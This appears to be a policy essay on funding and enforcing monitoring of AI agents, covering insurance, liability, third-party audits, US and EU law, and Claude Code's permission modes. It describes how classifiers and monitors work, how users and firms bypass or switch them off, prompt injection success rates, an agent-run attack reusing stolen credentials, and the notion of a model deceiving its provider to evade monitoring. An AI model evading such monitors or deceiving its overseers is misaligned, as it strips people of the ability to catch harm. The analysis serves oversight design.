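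That changed when ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021. Claims rose sharply and insurers raised their prices. Insurers now commonly include multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, among the minimum controls they require. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread it much earlier, and reduced the damage from ransomware, if competition hadn't weakened their bargaining position. Tech Policy Press credits insurers with an earlier role, tracing the spread of multi-factor authentication to their nervousness in the 2010s about risks they couldn't assess.

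Researchers are generally sceptical that cyber insurers have made their customers more secure. Trout cites a 2021 study by Talesh and Cunningham, which found that insurers' new technology and data had changed their behaviour very little. Trout also cites work by Schwarcz and Wolff on insurers that hire lawyers to keep damaging information hidden after a breach. This may reduce the customer's liability, but makes it harder for others to learn from the attack.

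Trout and colleagues are more optimistic. They rank large insurers by claims as a share of premiums and find that the gap between the lowest quarter and the highest widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. They take this as a sign that careful insurers protected their customers better. But sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap, and a year of large, unevenly spread losses would widen it even if careful insurers made no difference. Low claims can also mean that an insurer chose safer customers or charged more.

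They also cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% for the whole economy. That is better evidence, though companies that buy insurance may have been more careful from the start.

The cyber evidence suggests at most that insurers will insist on a simple protection once its absence has cost them a lot of money. Serious losses from AI agents might lead them to insist on monitoring too. But multi-factor authentication is fairly easy to verify and takes the user a few seconds. Monitoring is harder to verify because it can be on at its loosest setting, with staff who approve everything it flags. An insurer could learn from the provider that the wholesaler's check was running, but might discover only after the supplier's order book was gone that nobody was reading the alerts.

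## The case for required monitoring checked by someone the firm does not choose

The supplier, a court or a regulator would face the same problem as the insurer, because nobody outside the wholesaler can easily tell whether its monitoring works. Some people therefore conclude that contracts, liability and insurance will all fall short. If neither the provider nor the deployer gains enough from monitoring to pay for it, and either can pretend to do it, the law has to require monitoring and someone neither firm chose has to check it.

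An inspector can find a missing check before anything goes wrong, whereas a victim who sues has to identify the firm responsible, prove the case and hope the firm can pay. The fine needed to deter a firm can also be much smaller than the harm. The wholesaler saves a net $14,000 a year by turning its check off. If inspectors visited one firm in 20 each year and always noticed a missing check, a fine of $280,000 would cancel that saving. A wholesaler with $1 million could pay that fine but not for $4 million of harm to the supplier and the shops.

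An article in Fortune (2026) makes a similar argument about the largest providers. It points out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem may fly, and that drug companies don't have the final say on their own trials. By contrast, AI companies build the models and also decide what counts as passing a safety test. An outside review published in October 2026 found that OpenAI's internal monitoring had not covered some training runs, and OpenAI then extended its coverage.

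### How a provider can comply and still do too little

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models why paperwork alone may not be enough. In the model, a provider sells an AI system to a deployer. The provider first chooses the system's auditability (how much outsiders can find out about it) and how much effort to put into mitigation, which lowers the chance of harm. The deployer sees both choices and then decides how closely to monitor the provider. If harm follows and there is evidence, a regulator can fine the provider and the deployer can recover part of its loss.

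"Monitoring" in this model means gathering evidence against the provider. A classifier that the provider runs to block harmful answers or stop an agent from deleting something would count as mitigation, not monitoring.

How much a deployer monitors depends on lock-in, the cost of leaving a provider after building systems around its model. The deployer may have trained the model further on its own data, written hundreds of prompts for it and connected its tools to it. A deployer that finds a fault can threaten to leave or demand compensation, but the threat is weak if leaving would be very expensive. Evidence of faults is then worth less to the deployer, so it gathers less. The provider is then less likely to be fined and puts less effort into mitigation.

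Buyers or regulators usually set a minimum for auditability, such as required documents and standard tests. In the model, the provider meets this minimum exactly, because more openness would cost money and make a fine more likely. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the provider does this while doing less mitigation than would be best for society.

In their worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 without mitigation, and each unit of mitigation lowers it by the same amount. With most other quantities set to 1, the provider chooses mitigation of

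*e* = 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*) / (1 + *m*) + *Δ*

up to a maximum of 0.6, at which no harm is left. Here *t* is the minimum auditability (0.2 in the example), *m* is how much the deployer monitors, and *Δ* is the strength of independent audits. All three raise the provider's risk of a fine. Dividing by 1 + *m* captures a further reason to mitigate, which is that a deployer with less harm to fear will monitor less.

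| Setting | Deployer's monitoring | Provider's mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching, no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the last row, the deployer stops monitoring because there is no harm left to gather evidence about. The wholesaler still couldn't safely turn off the check on its agent, because that check prevents the harm.

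The audit accounts for most of the reduction in harm in that row. Under Burnat and Davidson's formulas, an audit strength of about 0.42 would remove all the harm no matter how hard it was to switch, and the example uses 1. But they chose the numbers for illustration, and harm falls to zero only because those numbers make complete mitigation possible and worth its cost. No real classifier catches everything.

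The table overstates how much easier switching would reduce harm to outsiders, because the example assumes the deployer bears the whole loss. The wholesaler would bear about 9% of it. With that share in the formulas, the chance of harm is 0.41 with high lock-in and 0.40 with easier switching, because a deployer that loses little has little reason to gather evidence, even if it can switch easily.

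In the model, strict liability has the same effect as audits of the same strength, as long as victims can collect without relying on evidence that the provider controls. Raising the minimum auditability from 0.2 to about 0.92 would also remove all the harm in the example, if the provider opened up its systems and didn't just write longer reports. Supporters of audits would reply that victims often can't collect and that providers often do just write longer reports.

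### Who chooses and pays the checker

Burnat and Davidson accept that an audit can become proxy compliance, because the auditor and the firm may both want to look rigorous. That risk is greatest when the firm chooses and pays the auditor, as it would under most current proposals for AI.

Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify providers that volunteer. In return, those providers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest providers to hire licensed private verifiers. Connecticut has already set up a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

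Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that a verifier depends on repeat business. A provider can shop around for the most lenient verifier, so competition rewards leniency. Companies selling securities chose among credit-rating agencies in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil thinks a legal shield makes this worse, because the provider then stops looking for ways to reduce risk beyond what the certificate requires.

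Defenders of firm-paid certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products for more than a century and now charges the manufacturers. Weil replies that people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want an honest test. The shops waiting for their deliveries don't buy the wholesaler's agent, so they can't demand a better certificate.

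The usual safeguard is for the government to license verifiers and remove the lenient ones. But Weil argues that a government able to second-guess verifiers' technical judgments would have little need for private verifiers. Weil would instead require liability insurance, so that the verifier loses money when it is wrong, but still wants public oversight for catastrophes too large to insure.

The best evidence on how checkers are paid comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many plants there that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they hire and pay the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

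The old system already had formal safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

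The experiment covered 473 plants and ran for two years. The researchers put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
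- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new rules made such false readings about 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely.

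Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show which mattered most. They present separate, weaker evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another, because repeat visits do little if the auditor still needs the plant to rehire it, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. The money in the pool was raised for the study, so the results don't show how firms would react to paying a levy. Roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year under either set of rules.

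The findings weaken Weil's objection to public oversight. The new rules as a whole made false readings much rarer, even though the engineering colleges repeated only a fifth of the auditors' work. But two people can measure pollution with the same equipment, and AI monitoring has no equivalent measurement.

A planted test might come closest. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes what there is to find and sees whether the inspector reports it. A checker could plant harmful commands in a safe copy of the wholesaler's ordering system, count how many the monitor blocked, and see whether anyone answered the alerts. A second checker could repeat some of the tests to see whether the first had been honest.

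In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warn against the government paying private checkers for each violation they find. In their model, AI companies can see how good a checker is before deciding how safe to be. A good checker deters violations, so it finds none and earns nothing, which leaves checkers no reason to buy better tools. A flat fee doesn't help either if the government can't tell good checkers from bad ones.

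Bova and colleagues recommend paying checkers unless the government finds they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose good tools cost a checker $1 million a year and cheap ones catch nothing. If the government discovers every miss, any fee above $1 million makes the good tools worth buying. If it discovers only half, a checker with cheap tools keeps its fee half the time, so the fee has to exceed $2 million. The scheme therefore works only if the government does some monitoring itself.

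### What the law requires now

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU's AI Act and three US state laws require large or high-risk providers to watch for problems, describe their safeguards or report accidents. None specifically requires a firm to run software that checks each request or action.

| Law | Duty while the system is in use | Documents and reports | Outside audit | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
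| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs | Monitoring plan; serious-incident reports | Not under these articles | Provider |
| California, SB 53 | Follow the provider's own safety framework | Framework, model reports; incidents within 15 days | No | Provider |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | No | Provider, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
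| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same as New York | Every year from 2028 | Provider, including the auditor's bill and a share of the state's costs |

Article 72 comes closest to requiring a running monitor. Providers must keep collecting data on how their high-risk systems perform in use, which could reveal a pattern of failures. They can comply without blocking any actions. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. Burnat and Davidson point out that such a duty achieves little if firms under-report or nobody follows up. Both articles depend on the "high-risk" category, and because the EU has postponed the main rules for that category, they are unlikely to have much effect before December 2027. Deployers of these systems have their own duties under Article 26.

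California's is the only one of the state laws already in force. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois act phases in from then until January 2028. All three cover "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on providers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), all three laws define this risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The wholesaler's $4.4 million accident falls far below the $1 billion threshold.

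A framework can still make monitoring compulsory indirectly. If a provider promises in its framework that a classifier will screen every request for help with weapons, turning the classifier off would break the law. But the provider writes the framework, so it can avoid this obligation by promising less.

The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the 72-hour reporting period starts when the provider learns enough to believe that an incident has happened. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its provider to get around monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A provider that doesn't monitor will rarely learn of such deception, so monitoring creates a reporting duty that the provider would otherwise usually avoid, as with the wholesaler's logs in a lawsuit.

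Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from documents that companies write about themselves to verification by someone else. The auditor reports on whether the provider has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor also assesses the provider's internal controls and can see unredacted versions of everything the provider publishes under the act. Within 30 days, the provider must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, and it may redact trade secrets and security details from that copy.

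But the provider chooses and pays the auditor. The act bars either party from having a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, but a provider can still replace a strict auditor the following year. Gujarat's old system had stronger rules against auditors getting too close to the plants they audited. It made plants change auditors after three years, and nearly a third of readings were still false.

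The fines are also small for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois and New York can fine a provider up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million. Even a guaranteed fine of $3 million wouldn't be enough on its own to persuade a provider to spend $50 million on monitoring, as in the earlier example. Bad publicity from a failed audit might persuade it, if the published version of the audit still showed what went wrong.

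These laws could become stricter. New York's financial regulator enforces the state's law and has broad power to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Virginia is studying how to license private verifiers. In California, Weil wrote in July 2026 that SB 813, a bill to protect certified companies from lawsuits, had failed. But in October, the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* listed SB 813 among the year's new laws. The coalition, an advocacy group, said it asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verifiers. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors.

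### Small firms, scarce auditors, privacy and box-ticking

A requirement that applies to everyone will sometimes make firms pay for monitoring that isn't worth having. In the earlier case where an accident would cost outsiders only $500,000, a law requiring the wholesaler's check would waste $6,500 a year. Bova and colleagues find the same problem in their model, where private regulators slow companies down needlessly if the risk is low.

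The state laws exempt small firms from most duties to avoid burdening them, but these are the firms most likely to be judgment-proof, for which the case for inspection is strongest. A law could instead cover only agents with the power to do serious damage, such as deleting another company's records or moving large sums of money. If an inspection cost $4,000 and inspectors visited one firm in 20 each year, the average cost would be $200 per firm a year. The $20,000 for the monitoring itself would be a much heavier burden, so making monitoring cheaper and less disruptive would help small firms more than making inspections cheaper.

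For the large providers, the shortage of auditors may be a bigger problem than the cost. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says the Illinois law relies on a profession that doesn't exist. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the required independence. Many people who understand these models have probably worked for a provider or hope to. Random assignment helps less when only two or three firms can do the work and every provider knows all of them.

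Outside checkers can also create the privacy problems that make customers dislike monitoring. An auditor who reads a provider's logs may see patients' records or a law firm's confidential documents. Illinois lets providers restrict auditors' note-taking and forbid them to copy material or take it off the premises. These limits reduce the risk of a leak but make it harder for an auditor to prove a finding or for anyone else to repeat the work.

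Some checks need very little private data. An inspector can confirm from the settings that a monitor is on, and a planted test can use invented orders and patients. But someone has to read some real cases to find out whether employees handled real alerts properly. Customers whose providers promise not to store their prompts would have to give up part of that promise or accept a weaker audit.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. An auditor who only compares a provider's conduct with its framework may approve a vague framework and a poor monitor. Planted tests are better because they measure whether the monitor catches anything, but a provider that knows the tests can adjust its monitor to pass them. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. The wholesaler could likewise turn its check on for an inspection and off afterwards, unless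 the inspector could see from the provider's records how long the check had been running.

### Paying by fee, levy or tax

Firms can pay for checks through a fee to the checker or a levy that the regulator collects from all firms, or the government can pay from tax revenue. Who pays is a separate question from who chooses the checker. A firm could pay a fixed fee to an auditor that the regulator assigned, and the auditor would have little reason to please the firm. A levy would change very little if each firm still chose its own auditor, because the auditor would depend on the firm for next year's work. The table assumes the usual combinations of who pays and who chooses.

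| Funding | Who usually chooses the checker | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | The firm | The firm and its customers | The checker wants the firm to rehire it |
| Levy | The regulator | All regulated firms and their customers | Careful and careless firms may pay the same |
| Tax | The regulator | Taxpayers | Funding depends on the yearly budget, and AI looks cheaper than it is |

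From January 2027, Illinois and New York will charge large providers something like a levy, with the cost split among them. Providers in New York will pay assessments to fund the regulator's office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois may charge large providers for the cost of running its law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But the Illinois levy will pay only for the state's administration, and each provider will pay its own auditor directly. To copy the Gujarat system, Illinois would have to put the auditors' fees into the same pool and assign the auditors itself.

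Large providers could easily afford this. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and repeating a fifth of the work adds $400,000. Even a provider with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the law covers, would pay less than 0.5% of its revenue. Gujarat's pool paid auditors nearly twice what plants had been paying, and a properly funded AI audit would probably cost more than one a provider had bargained down.

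A flat levy gives a firm no reason to monitor, because the firm pays the same whether its monitor is on or off. The regulator could change this by refunding part of the levy to firms that pass an inspection. In the earlier example, a rebate of $2,000 a year was enough to keep the wholesaler's check on if computing was free. A $2,000 levy that the wholesaler got back by passing would have the same effect, and the money kept from firms that failed could help pay the inspectors. But the regulator would have to inspect every firm that claimed a refund, or rely on the provider's records.

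Taxpayers also have a reason to contribute, since they include most of the people whom monitoring protects. Tax funding also suits cases where there are few firms to charge or the firms are hard to find, as with companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. But the firms creating the risk then don't pay for checking it, so they may use risky agents more than they would if the price included inspection. A government could charge providers and large deployers a levy for their own audits, and use tax revenue to research better tests and inspect small firms.

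## Is it price or interruption that makes users switch monitoring off?

The wholesaler switched off even a free check because of the interruptions, but the figures in that example were invented. If real users mostly object to the price, free monitoring solves much of the problem, which favours leaving decisions about monitoring to providers and their customers. If they mostly object to the interruptions, liability or a rebate might still give them enough reason to keep monitoring on, but a law requiring a person to approve every action could lead people to approve everything without checking.

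The best evidence comes from Claude Code. Its users can choose between frequent interruptions, a classifier and almost no checking, and Anthropic changed the classifier's price in the summer of 2026.

### Three ways to run Claude Code

In auto mode, Claude Code replaces the approval prompts of manual mode with the classifier. Anthropic pairs the classifier with a probe that scans the files and web pages Claude reads and warns Claude if they seem to contain planted instructions. When the classifier blocks something, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

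The "dangerously-skip-permissions" option turns on bypass mode, in which nearly everything runs without a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake can't damage anything important.

| Mode | Extra charge | Interruptions | Who checks the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | None | Many | The user |
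| Auto, before August 2026 | The classifier's tokens | Few | A classifier |
| Auto, since the charge ended | None for most users | Few | A classifier |
| Bypass | None | Almost none | Almost nobody |

Price can't explain why a user moves from manual to bypass mode, because the move doesn't avoid any charge. But a user who chose bypass over auto mode before August 2026 may have been avoiding the charge for the classifier.

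### A free check that many users avoided

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) at least once. By June 2026, about half of active terminal users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly as permissive.

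These numbers overstate how many people took a risk. Some of the sessions in bypass mode presumably ran in isolated environments, as Anthropic recommends, and the 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" only once.

Many users also had no convenient alternative at first. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a preview for its Team plan. It extended the mode to the cheaper Pro plan in late May and to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud in early June, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). In April, a Pro subscriber tired of prompts could bypass them or set up a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer. Anthropic describes the sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability.

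People also approve less by hand as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, based on millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been keener to give it autonomy from the start, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

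The experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users no longer approving each step and instead intervening when something goes wrong. That's plausible, but most interruptions seem to have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical context, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. An engineer watching for trouble would have had only nine seconds to stop the deletion at PocketOS.

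The same study found a similar pattern among customers using Anthropic's API. Some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks usually take more steps, so approving each step would mean more interruptions. Human approval uses no classifier tokens for either kind of task, so the difference again suggests that the reason is interruption rather than price.

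### How much protection users gave up

Users approved 97% of permission prompts by August 2026, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Users could approve this many without being careless, because most commands are safe. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do push back on some things, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a permission prompt does.

Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

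The testers caught just six commands that the classifier missed. Having them review every command as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with a live database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

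If ordinary users are like these testers, they lose very little protection by switching from manual to bypass mode, because tired users were hardly checking anyway. They lose far more by switching from auto to bypass mode.

Suppose the wholesaler's employees approve the agent's commands as the testers did, and this lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to about 1.7%. This reduction is worth about $1,100 a year to the wholesaler and about $12,000 to everyone combined. If approvals take ten minutes a day from someone paid $40 an hour, they cost the wholesaler about $1,700 a year. The wholesaler therefore saves money by turning approvals off, even though their total benefit exceeds their cost and no provider charges for them.

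A classifier that caught 89% of dangerous commands would be worth about $7,100 a year to the wholesaler. If the classifier were free, the wholesaler would keep it on as long as delays and false alarms cost less than about $7,100 a year.

Protection against prompt injection depends heavily on the model. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, which uses a classifier, and 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, which does not. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in its coding agent Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded under automatic review and 19.03% with full access. On this test, switching off the check added very little risk for Claude users but more than tripled it for Codex users. An Anthropic customer who bypasses the classifier may therefore face less risk of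 prompt injection than an OpenAI customer who leaves the check on.

Replacing routine prompts with fewer, more important questions might make people pay more attention, but they may still follow the agent's lead. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Anthropic randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since choices like these often have more than one reasonable answer, but a reviewer who usually agrees with the agent adds little protection when it is wrong.

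### What happened when the classifier became free

Until August 2026, users paid for the extra tokens the classifier used, but few would have seen a separate bill. For subscribers, Anthropic counted the classifier's calls toward their usage limits, so they reached those limits a little sooner. Companies that use the API or a cloud reseller pay by the token, but the engineer whose work is interrupted usually isn't the person who pays the bill.

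Anthropic dropped the charge for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions on 7 August. On 14 August, *PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported that auto mode had become the default for new sessions on those plans that day. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, though some saw a one-time offer to switch, so someone who had deliberately made bypass mode the default could stay in it.

Customers on the API, the Enterprise plan and the three big clouds waited longer. According to the Claude Code changelog, Anthropic moved their classifier to its own servers by default on 19 September and stopped charging for it. On 25 September, it made auto mode the starting mode for sessions through the clouds, unless the customer had configured something else. Current documentation lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

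| Dates in 2026 | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Cloud customers |
|---|---|---|
| Until 6 August | Charged, user must turn it on | Charged, user must turn it on |
| 7–13 August | Free, user must turn it on | Charged, user must turn it on |
| 14 August–18 September | Free, on by default | Charged, user must turn it on |
| 19–24 September | Free, user can turn it off | Free, user must turn it on |
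| From 25 September | Free, on by default | Free, on by default |

Neither the changelog nor the October update to Anthropic's August announcement gives figures for how many users bypassed checks after these changes. Even with those figures, the effects of the two changes would be hard to separate. Subscribers had only one week in which the classifier was free but not yet the default. Anthropic announced both changes on the same day, along with the results of its experiment on testers, so a rise in auto mode use during that week could have come from the publicity. On 26 August, Anthropic also added a one-keystroke switch to auto mode on shell-command prompts.

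Cloud customers kept paying for several weeks after subscribers stopped, which makes them a possible comparison group. But they are mostly organisations whose administrators choose settings for many people, while Pro and Max subscribers choose for themselves. A difference in how often the two groups switch monitoring off might therefore have nothing to do with the charge.

A prompt in Claude Code could show how much the charge matters. If the free classifier isn't available, Claude Code may fall back to a version that uses billed requests. Since 23 September, users of Claude Code in two popular programming tools have had to choose "Continue" or "Stop" when this happens. The share who choose "Stop" would roughly measure how many object to paying, though some would stop simply because a new message had alarmed them.

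Some companies were willing to pay. Adobe's merchandising platform team, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health had all made auto mode their usual way of working before Anthropic dropped the charge. Garner Health had set it as the default for all 550 employees. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were pushing engineers to bypass the checks. For these customers the interruptions mattered more than the token charge, but Anthropic chose which customers to feature and was unlikely to pick one that found the classifier too expensive.

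Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes. The classifier may not cause all of that difference, since Anthropic's most enthusiastic customers probably adopted auto mode first. But if the classifier raises an engineer's output by even a few percent, that is probably worth much more than the cost of the few tokens it uses.

### What firms do when they pay by use

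Price probably influences managers more than it does engineers. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* draws on leaked messages and internal dashboards from half a dozen companies, including Amazon, Adobe and Atlassian. As AI providers moved from flat fees to charging by use, companies asked employees to choose less powerful models, and some cut off access to certain models. Adobe was ending unlimited access to Claude. At least one company's AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month.

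Billing by tokens is spreading. Landymore, writing for Futurism, reported that GitHub was moving every plan for its coding assistant Copilot to it. Some companies have tried hard to use fewer tokens. 404 Media's podcast episode *The AI Tokenpocalypse Is Here* mentions a tool that makes models talk like cavemen.

A company that counts words this closely would probably notice a charge for monitoring. If a classifier added 1% to a $15 million monthly bill, dropping it would save $150,000 a month. But the company could usually save more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) described companies that had handed out AI licences liberally and whose employees then used AI for tasks as trivial as checking the weather. Stopping such use or moving simple tasks to a cheaper model could save more than 1% without reducing safety.

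The cuts 404 Media describes are to models and usage, so they are only indirect evidence about monitoring. They show that large firms respond quickly to usage-based charges, but not that a firm would single out a safety check to cut, particularly if the check were a small or hard-to-see part of the bill.

Price and interruption may each explain why different people switch monitoring off. An engineer who has to approve commands all day has a reason to turn off even a free check, while a finance department may want to drop a paid one that never interrupts its work. Making the check free helps with the finance department, but not with the engineer unless the check also interrupts less. Auto mode changed both the price and the amount of interruption for anyone who had been using manual approval.

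### Users who were mostly risking their own work

Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, and some rest on a selected sample. For instance, in real sessions from May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The sample included only sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and another AI model graded the harm. The comparison also leaves out bypass mode, so it doesn't show how much harm a user risks by having no check.

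A bigger problem for deciding who should pay is that the user or the user's employer would suffer much of the harm in these cases. Anthropic's examples of severe harm are a leak of a company's entire source code and the deletion of rows from a live database. If people skip a free check that protects their own work, they will probably be even less willing to accept one that mainly protects strangers. The wholesaler's employees have some reason to worry about losing its files, but much less reason to worry about the supplier's order book.

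An employer worried about its own losses can have an administrator set Claude Code's default mode for the whole organisation, but suppliers and shops have no comparable setting for the wholesaler's agent.

### An experiment that would separate price from default

A provider could answer the question by randomly assigning new customers to four groups. Two groups would pay for the classifier's tokens and two would get them free. Within each pair, one group would start in auto mode and the other in manual mode, and everyone could switch at any time. After several months, the provider would compare how many sessions in each group still had the classifier on and how many bypassed all checks.

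Comparing paying and free groups with the same default would show the effect of price, and comparing groups that paid the same but had different defaults would show the effect of the default. If making classifiers free greatly increased their use only among customers who had to turn them on, price would matter mainly when people make an active choice, and a provider could charge for monitoring as long as it was on from the start.

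People may keep a default setting simply because they never think about it, so varying the default doesn't directly test the effect of interruption. To do that, the provider could also vary how many times Claude tries to work around a block before asking the user. The classifier would block the same kinds of action for everyone, but Claude would ask some customers about blocks more often.

The provider should choose customers who pay by the token, because subscribers might never notice the charge. It should assign whole companies rather than individual engineers, since administrators set defaults and colleagues copy one another. If people acted independently, about 7,000 in each group would be enough to detect a fall in bypassing from 25% to 23%. Assigning whole companies would require more people, but a provider with a coding agent as popular as Claude Code could probably find them.

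The provider should also record whose systems each dangerous action would have damaged. A wholesaler might leave a free check turned on while the agent handles the wholesaler's own files, but bypass it when the agent logs in to the supplier's warehouse system.

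## Can a provider insist on monitoring when customers object?

A provider could stop the wholesaler from bypassing the check in the supplier's system by making the check compulsory, but the wholesaler might then move to a provider that doesn't require it. Leaving monitoring to providers and their customers works only if providers keep the check compulsory even when they lose customers over it. Supporters of legal requirements expect providers to make it optional instead, because they lose money when customers leave and most of the people the check protects aren't their customers.

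Anthropic put this to the test in 2026 by making its business customers accept stored records of how they used its most capable models.

### Why some misuse shows only in stored records

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from an engineer doing their job.

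An example with invented numbers shows how much the combination adds. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are 50 times as likely as other users to ask any one of three such questions. The chance that an account belongs to an attacker is about 0.05% after one question, 2.4% after two and 56% after three. A classifier that scores each request alone never gets above 0.05%. This calculation overstates how well the method works because it treats the questions as independent, when a security consultant may well ask all three.

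Real attacks also stretch over many sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Stolen credentials are hard to spot in any single request because the request comes from a valid account. Detecting the thief requires noticing a change from the account's usual behaviour, so someone must have a record of that behaviour.

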